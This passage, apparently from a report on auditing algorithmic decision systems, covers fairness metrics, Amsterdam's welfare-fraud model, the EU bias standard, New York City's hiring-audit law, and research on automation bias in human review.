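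The test result also depends on which rate a group is compared with. In its assurance case, the office allowed no group to be investigated and cleared at more than 1.5 times the average rate. The average is 5%, so group B's 7% passes at 1.4 times the average, even though it is 1.75 times group A's rate. Group B's higher rate raises the average, which makes the difference look smaller.

The last row of the table approximates precision, the share of flags that are right:

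precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

If every stopped payment was justified, a flag is equally reliable in both groups. A manager could cite this in good faith as evidence of equal treatment, while a claimant in group B could cite the 1.75 as evidence of unequal treatment.

The four-fifths rule was not meant to settle such a dispute alone. Under the regulation, smaller differences can still be adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not be if they rest on small numbers.

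The rule's future in the United States is in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The department said the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the opinion does not change the statute or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

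The constitutional objection is to holding employers liable for a disparity. An organisation can still calculate the ratio to decide where to look for faults, and it would be unwise to stop doing so.

### Wrong stops and missed mistakes

A stopped payment doesn't prove that the flag was right. The caseworker may have trusted the score, or the income in the payroll register may have belonged to someone else. Appeals reveal some of these errors, but not everyone appeals.

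If experienced caseworkers reviewed the stopped claims without seeing the scores, they might find that 10% of the stops in group A and 30% in group B were unjustified. Precision would then be 45% in group A and 35% in group B, not equal as it first appeared. The share of all claims that the model wrongly flagged would rise to 4.4% in group A and 9.1% in group B.

The 54,000 unflagged claims are a bigger gap in the evidence. Without knowing how many of them are correct, the office can't calculate the false positive rate, the chance that someone with a correct claim gets flagged anyway:

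false positive rate = wrong flags ÷ all correct claims

The office can estimate this by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. In this example, it checks 1,000 from each group and finds mistakes in 11 from group A and 20 from group B. That suggests the model missed about 400 mistaken claims in group A and 350 in group B. If all the stops were justified, group A had about 2,000 mistaken claims in total and group B about 1,750. The false positive rate is then 4.2% in group A (1,600 ÷ 38,000) and 7.7% in group B (1,400 ÷ 18,250).

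These samples give a fairly good estimate of the false positive rate but a poor estimate of how many mistakes the model misses. With 11 mistakes found in 1,000 sampled claims, the model could have missed between about 230 and 720 mistakes in group A, so it may catch anywhere from 69% to 87% of them.

Random checks also burden people whom nobody suspects. The office could keep the burden small by using only documents it already holds and by not stopping payments based on the check. It should still check some claims at random, because otherwise it will keep training the model only on the kinds of claim the office already investigates.

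### Why the measures conflict

A system usually cannot do well on every measure of fairness. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, gives the example of a hiring tool with 100 applicants from each of two groups, where 50 applicants in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. Recommending 30 applicants from each group gives both groups the same selection rate. To find the same share of qualified applicants in each group, say 80%, the tool would have to recommend at least 40 people from the first group and 16 from the second.

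The conflict between precision and the false positive rate follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group's claims that contain a mistake, *t* the share of those mistakes that the model catches, and *v* its precision. Out of *N* claims, the model correctly flags *tpN*. For each correct flag there are (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* correct claims gives

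false positive rate = *t* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v*

At the benefits office, *t* is about 80% and *v* is 50% in both groups, but *p* is 5% in group A and 8.75% in group B. The formula gives the same false positive rates as before, 4.2% and 7.7%. When *p* differs between groups, a model that catches the same share of mistakes in both with the same precision must have different false positive rates. The only exceptions are a model that never flags a correct claim and one that never catches a mistake.

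The office could close the gap by raising the threshold for group B, but it would then catch fewer of that group's mistakes. It could also close the gap by flagging about 1,300 more correct claims in group A, but that would put more people through needless investigations without helping anyone in group B.

This result rules out equality on every measure at once, but improving one measure doesn't always make another worse. If people in group B are more often mixed up with someone else in the payroll register, fixing the register could reduce that group's wrong flags and make its flags more reliable. The office should look for such faults before it accepts a trade-off. It should also check whether mistakes really are more common in group B, since investigators may have been stricter with that group.

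Any remaining conflict is about who should bear the system's errors. A data scientist can calculate the options but has no special authority to choose among them. For a public benefits office, the legislature or an accountable official should make the choice and publish the reasons, preferably after hearing from claimants.

### Small groups and missing data

When groups are small, chance alone can make their selection rates differ enough to suggest unequal treatment. Suppose an employer gives every applicant a 50% chance of an interview and has 20 applicants from each of two groups. One group's interview rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about 46% of the time. With 1,000 applicants from each group, this would almost never happen. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) also found in simulations that the rule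 often indicated adverse impact when the groups did not differ.

A small group may be treated unequally even if its result isn't statistically significant. If the model flags 12 of 100 people with a rare disability, the 95% confidence interval for their flag rate is about 7% to 20%, so they may face the same rate as everyone else or twice that rate. To learn more, the office could read the individual files and, if the model hasn't changed much, combine several years of data.

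Organisations often don't know which group each person belongs to. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop collecting the workforce data it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Those data alone would not have been enough to test a hiring tool, because testing also requires data on the applicants the tool rejected. But the vote removes one source that regulators could use to decide which employers to examine.

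Some organisations guess people's ethnicity from their names or addresses, and errors in these guesses tend to make disparities look smaller. If the benefits office put 20% of each group in the wrong group, regardless of who was flagged, the measured flag rates would be 8.7% and 12%. The ratio would fall from 1.75 to 1.38 without any change in how the office treated anyone.

Asking people directly is more accurate, but some will refuse, particularly if they fear that a caseworker will see the answer. EU law lets organisations use sensitive data to test for bias only when "strictly necessary", and the standards bodies have not defined when that is. Davenport, who convenes the responsible working group, asks in the 2025 slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* how anyone could standardise the phrase, and says help would be welcome.

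### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair model for checking welfare applications. The city wanted the model, Smart Check, to reduce the number of investigations, find mistakes in a higher share of them, avoid bias and outperform caseworkers. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes what happened.

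The model scored each application using 15 characteristics, none of which was gender or ethnic background, and sent those scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. The city had trained it on past investigations, and more than half of the applications in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally picked out only about 7%. The city admitted that staff had applied this label subjectively.

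To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city compared the share of each group that the model had wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

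The verdict again depended on the measure. In one set of results for the original model, Lighthouse Reports found these rates:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch citizenship on the first three measures, but Dutch citizens on the last, because flags against them were more likely to be wrong.

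The city reweighted the past cases and retrained the model. Among applications that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among applications that had not merited investigation. This almost eliminated the gap in how often Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged, but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, also fared worse.

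Before the pilot ended, the City of Amsterdam reported in the Dutch algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. The city used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, but the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. In late November, the city announced it would shelve the project.

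A threshold set too low may explain the extra investigations, because mistakes were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but applicants may have changed since 2021, or three months of data may have been too little to rule out chance. The city also couldn't compare the model with its caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had completely replaced their screening. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers would have allowed that comparison.

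Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned the totals. The city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, and some results differed from those in its bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation and thought the conclusions were substantively the same, but an auditor could have confirmed that if the city had kept better records.

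Amsterdam deserves credit for running a pilot and acting on what it found. If it had relied on the results from after retraining, it would probably have put the model into regular use and told residents it was fair.

### The bias profile in prEN 18283

The European standards bodies are writing a standard on bias, prEN 18283, to support the EU AI Act's rules on data. They opened a draft for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, the draft states that providers can't optimise every measure of fairness at once and requires them to record their choices in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

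To write the profile, the provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. It chooses and justifies a measure for each risk, and sets the acceptable error before testing. For the benefits model, the provider might record that disabled claimants risk being investigated needlessly. It would measure this by the share of them who are flagged and then cleared, and accept at most 1.25 times the share for other claimants.

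The draft also puts the burden of proof on the provider, whose tests must show that the system is acceptable. This matters most for small groups. If the flag rate for the 100 people with a rare disability must not exceed 15%, an observed rate of 12% isn't enough, because the true rate could be as high as 20%. The provider would need more data or a lower observed rate.

But the provider still chooses the measure and the limit. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* says the standard covers bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their own specification. *Standardised bias?* gives two reasons why standards bodies might avoid deciding what fairness means. Critics doubt that they have the legitimacy to do so, and stakeholders with opposing interests may never agree. Leaving the choice to companies avoids that dispute, but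 companies have no better claim to decide than standards bodies do.

Testing is mandatory for the data and the system's output, but only recommended for real-world outcomes. A vendor could therefore test the flags at the benefits office without finding out whose payments stopped. Napolitano also objects that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so the people affected can't challenge a limit they don't know about. A public body could fix both problems for its own systems by testing outcomes and publishing the profile.

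### Passing a test without being fair

Tests are easier to pass when the organisation being tested knows how they work. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) points out that US courts use statistical tests to review past practices and decide whether they need closer scrutiny. When developers adopt the same test as a target for their model, they can satisfy the formula without removing the cause of the disparity.

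The benefits office could equalise its flag rates by flagging another 2,400 randomly chosen claims from group A and telling caseworkers to close those files unread. Both groups would then have a flag rate of 14%, but group B would face as many investigations as before.

An organisation can also make its model look fair by choosing which groups to compare. For example, if a model flags 15% of younger women and older men but only 5% of younger men and older women, and the four groups are the same size, comparing by sex alone or by age alone will show a rate of 10% for every group. An auditor should therefore test combinations of characteristics where the groups are large enough, and confirm any surprising result on new data, since some combinations will look bad by chance.

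Several precautions make these tricks harder. The organisation should fix the outcome, groups and limits before it sees any results, and report every measure it calculated. The auditor should use data that the developers haven't seen and check what happened to the people the system flagged. The auditor should also repeat the test once the system is in use, because a model that looked fair earlier may no longer do so, as happened when Amsterdam piloted its retrained model.

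None of these precautions would catch a system with the wrong purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu call it "bias laundering" when officials turn a political choice into a technical target and an audit then gives it authority. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem and which alternatives they considered, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who suffers from its errors, and who can contest its decisions.

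The invented office could instead investigate 6,000 claims chosen at random. This would treat groups A and B alike, but it would find only about 375 of the roughly 3,750 mistaken claims among the 60,000. It would also put some 5,600 people through a needless investigation. If all the stops were justified, the model finds 3,000 mistaken claims and puts 3,000 people through a needless investigation. That is a strong argument for using the model, although 1,400 of the people investigated needlessly belong to group B, which makes only a third of the claims.

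## When the law requires an audit: New York City's hiring rule

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) made the city the first government in the world to require employers to obtain bias audits of commercial hiring software and publish the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Few employers have published an audit since, and outsiders can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

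### What employers have to do

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool". This means software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people, and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. Early screening counts, so a program that sorts CVs can need an audit even if a manager makes the final choice. Searching for people who haven't applied yet does not count. An employer may use such a tool for a job tied to a New York office only if it meets three conditions:

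- An independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year.
- The employer's website shows a summary of the latest audit and the date the employer began using the tool.
- Candidates who live in the city have had ten business days' notice of the tool and of the characteristics it assesses.

An employer can meet the notice requirement with a general notice on its careers page. The notice must include instructions for requesting another selection process, but the city's rules don't require the employer to offer one.

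The auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers interview half their applicants, so this comparison can hide a large disparity in who gets an interview. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above the median. The ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.43, but the audit doesn't have to report it.

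The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation.

### How an employer can exempt itself

Under DCWP's rules, a tool "substantially assists or replaces" discretion only if the employer does one of three things:

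1. It relies on the tool's output alone.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. It uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

An employer that gives the score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and experience 30% needs an audit. If it raises the interview to 40% and lowers experience to 20%, it no longer needs one, even though the score's weight hasn't changed. Most employers probably never write such weights down, so it is hard to contradict a manager who says that recruiters consider the score "alongside everything else". A recruiter who starts at the top of a ranked list of 1,000 applicants may never reach the bottom half, but only someone who watched the recruiter work would know.

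The employer makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to tell anyone. A US federal agency that exempts a presumed high-impact use must at least put its reasons in writing. If a law like New York's covered the invented benefits office, its director could avoid an audit by saying that caseworkers give the score no more weight than the claimant's file.

The narrow definition's one advantage is that it gives employers a reason to rely less on software. But it means two employers can use the same product and only one needs an audit.

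### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured compliance by having 155 Cornell University students look for the documents as a job seeker would. The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, the 100 top-ranked internship providers, and employers they already knew had posted audits. They removed employers far from New York, which left 511, and drew 391 of these at random. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages without applying for a job. The researchers then checked what the students had found.

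Of the 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both. Posting may be even rarer among employers in general, because the list included some that the researchers already knew had posted audits.

None of this shows that the other 95% broke the law. An employer with no visible audit or notice may:

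- use no such tool;
- not know about the law;
- have decided that its tool falls outside the definition;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and be withholding it;
- have sent its notice by email or post;
- have put the documents where the students couldn't find them.

Some of these are breaches and some aren't, but outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When Consumer Reports emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been right, but the researchers had no way to check.

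The audits that employers posted had suspiciously good results. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues, in a companion study, that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well advise this, given the sums involved. Wright and colleagues calculate that the largest possible fine for a year of daily violations is $547,500. A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

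### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. They put the results into a dataset and checked every entry against the original.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is much higher than the nine in 386 partly because it counts whole audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, and one low ratio is enough for the audit to be counted. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each has a 2.3% chance (9 ÷ 386) of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio is about 38%. The larger and later sample may explain the rest of the difference. Some of the low ratios will also be due to chance, because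 the groups can be very small.

Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter:

lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

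The sample audit in the city's rules shows the effect. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate is 0.84. Another 250 applicants are of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

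In the real audits that disclosed enough data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 by this calculation. This is a worst case, because the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Many audits also reveal little about the employer that posted them. The rules let employers pool their data, and audits of HireVue's hiring tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some of the same results. Applicants to JetBlue can't tell how much of its audit concerns JetBlue. When real data are too scarce, an auditor can use "test data" instead, as 16% of the reports did. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results didn't measure how the tool treats people.

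### The state's audit of the enforcer

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that it received very few. This is not surprising, because an applicant who never gets a notice has no reason to suspect that a tool rejected them. Those who did want to complain may not have got through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 line, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.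 (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Nobody has proved these violations, but such a large difference suggests that DCWP's review was superficial. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or the technical help available from the city's technology office.

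The choice of companies was an even bigger weakness. DCWP took all 32 from lists of companies with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. An employer that used a covered tool but posted no audit could not have been in the sample.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its limited resources justified waiting for complaints. The first argument is weak because the agency had barely looked for non-compliance. The argument about resources is more reasonable. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) had already told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed.

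DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits, and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. The first two would have done the most to reach employers that post nothing.

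### What changed in 2026

DCWP now has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money, more staff, and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

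The rules have not changed. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still gives the version that took effect in July 2023, and DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, includes nothing on hiring tools. A change is still possible, because in 2022 the agency proposed fines for this law that weren't on its agenda. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

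A change in federal policy could also force the city to amend the law or the rules. They define the groups an audit must compare by referring to the workforce reports that employers file with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. If the federal government abolished those reports, it would be unclear which groups an audit must cover.

### Designing a better audit duty

Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and the agency to publish all audits in one place. This would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours, but an employer that considers itself exempt would still register nothing. To prevent that, Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. Some of those tools will matter little, so registration should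 be quick, and the city could require full audits only for tools that affect many applicants.

The enforcer also has to check employers that have registered nothing. It could pick 100 of them at random and require them to show how they screen applicants. If 12 used a scoring tool, the share among all unregistered employers would probably be between 7% and 20%. Nobody has such an estimate for New York today. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to start an investigation itself, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP could do so, and the law's text does not require a complaint first.

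Audits should cover more than race and sex, including at least age, disability and pregnancy. The law also doesn't require auditors to check whether a tool's scores have anything to do with the job, and a tool that ranked a large pool of applicants at random would get excellent impact ratios. Auditors should calculate the ratios at the cut-off each employer uses, and report how often the tool selects people whose race or sex is unknown.

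Auditors need data that the vendor usually holds, and those interviewed by Groves and colleagues often struggled to get it. The city has little power over vendors based elsewhere, but it could bar employers from using a tool unless the vendor gives the auditor access.

Removing the incentive to hide bad results is harder. The city could protect employers from being sued over the results they publish, but that would weaken rejected applicants' cases just when the evidence is strongest. It might be better to require every employer to send its full results to the regulator, which could then set a deadline for repairing or replacing the tool.

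### The case for the law

The law did create a market for auditors and give outsiders figures to examine. By late 2024, at least 11 firms were carrying out audits, and the results of 116 audits were public. Researchers could discover the problems with missing and random data only because employers had to publish their audit results.

Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly its recruiters choose without the software, and the law doesn't require employers to publish that.

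Connecticut's law draws on New York's but does not require audits. From October 2027, employers there must tell people about automated tools, the data the tools use and where the data come from. The Washington Legal Foundation reports that courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias, but no one has to run a test or publish the results. This is cheaper for employers and avoids audits based on random numbers, but it will give the public even less evidence about these tools than New York's flawed audits do.

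## Measuring human review and appeals

Many rules on AI decisions rely on a person to review the output. The exemptions for human decision-making in California's and New York City's rules, for example, make sense only if the reviewer would notice when the software is wrong. Auditors should therefore test human review as they would any other control, by checking whether mistakes get past it.

### Automation bias and what reviewers need

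People tend to defer to automated systems and check less for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. It can lead to errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. The caseworker in case 41,207 may have made this error by stopping payment even though the claimant had written to deny the income. Automation bias can also lead to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The invented benefits office makes omission part of its procedure, since no caseworker looks at the 54,000 claims that the model doesn't flag.

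The EU AI Act requires providers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

Reviewers also need time. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, 6,000 flags a year require 3,000 hours, or about two full-time caseworkers. An office that assigns only one can give each file no more than about 15 minutes on average. A longer review won't necessarily be better, though, because evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.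 Rejecting a flag should therefore take no more clicks than accepting it.

A reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the model, such as the claimant's letter, and feedback on which past decisions proved wrong. The reviewer also needs the authority to reject the model's flags without being penalized for it. If managers question caseworkers only about the flags they reject, stopping payment becomes the safer choice for them. An auditor can check performance targets and appraisals for this pressure.

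### Experiments with biased and mistaken advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist biased recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. About a third decided without AI recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned that the second could lead them to discriminate.

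The professionals followed the biased model as often as the fair one. Without a model, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the biased model they favoured men. But even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a model's advice, rather than automation bias. The model's bias still affected their choices overall, because a weak influence on each choice adds up if it always favours the same group.

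In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Untrained people followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 online participants had four minutes to pick three of five job candidates. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two from another group, and the fifth was unqualified. Without AI, participants favoured neither group. When a simulated AI recommended only one group, they favoured that group up to 90% of the time. Even some participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them. Because the four qualified candidates were about equally good,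 following the AI didn't mean choosing someone worse. Recruiters might resist more when candidates differ more clearly.

The experiment closest to the invented benefits office had right and wrong answers. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities that help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult questions about the rules, either alone or with chatbot suggestions that the researchers had written to be right or wrong. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the share of correct answers was:

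| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |

The results on the easy questions are the most worrying, although there were only four, because most caseworkers answered them correctly unless the chatbot contradicted them. Caseworkers also couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, and they agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. The chatbots still helped overall, with caseworkers averaging 49% across all 45 questions on their own and 70% with suggestions. Caseworkers whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate scored only 76%, so they would have done better by trusting it more.

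Specialists make the same mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and those whose ChatGPT answers contained planted errors did significantly worse.

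### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most evidence contradicts their central assumption, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy, so they often reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London, for example, judged face recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges regularly override risk scores, but often to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and they tend to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards other defendants with the same score.

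Green argues that requiring human oversight that doesn't work does harm, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency that should fix or abandon an inaccurate model can instead add a reviewer and keep using it. The reviewer then takes the blame for the model's errors. After a false face recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and the department disciplined the officers. Yet the department's leaders had chosen the software, which the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

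Green would keep people involved in decisions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

Wrong suggestions badly misled the caseworkers and radiologists, even though they were experts working on realistic questions. However, much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, while five of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks such as predicting reoffending. Background may also matter. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants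 from the US military academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow wrong advice on easy identification tasks.

Studies of real decisions are more encouraging. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero et al., 2026) reviews research on child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their discretion also reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and White children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. Judges in Kentucky, however, widened racial disparities by overriding recommended bail terms more harshly for Black defendants.

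Lee, Alvero and colleagues also ran an experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models, which gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and randomly chose which score admissions officers saw. Showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This is good evidence that officers didn't simply follow the score, but it doesn't rule out a meaningful influence. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the 95% confidence interval extends to an increase of about 1.1 points, which would be a quarter more admissions. The university also used the score to direct officers' attention, not to recommend a decision, so a flag recommending investigation could have more effect.

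Supporters of human oversight can also point to purposes other than catching errors. *Better Together*, an article on the EU AI Act, links human oversight to accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. A claimant may reasonably want to deal with someone who can listen and has to answer for the decision, but that person is of little use without the time or authority to change it.

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too general, given how well the child welfare staff did. But the variation between workplaces supports Green's proposal. An office can't assume its reviewers resemble those in Allegheny County rather than those in Kentucky, so it should have to test them.

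### Why override rates mislead

The override rate is the share of a model's recommendations that reviewers reject. It is an attractive measure because offices already have the data. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses this rate to judge whether oversight is merely nominal. Green notes that European and British data protection guidance treats decisions as effectively automated if reviewers agree with the system too often.

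Caseworkers at the invented office reject 3,000 of 6,000 flags, an override rate of 50%. Suppose 3,060 of the flags were wrong and 2,940 were right. The first two rows below compare careful caseworkers with ones who toss a coin. The last two show an override rate of 2%, first with a much better model and then with the original model.

| Review | Override rate | Wrong flags rejected | Right flags rejected | Wrong stops |
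|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, original model | 50% | 2,700 of 3,060 | 300 of 2,940 | 360 |
| Coin toss, original model | 50% | 1,530 of 3,060 | 1,470 of 2,940 | 1,530 |
| Careful, better model | 2% | 114 of 120 | 6 of 5,880 | 6 |
| Hurried, original model | 2% | 120 of 3,060 | 0 of 2,940 | 2,940 |

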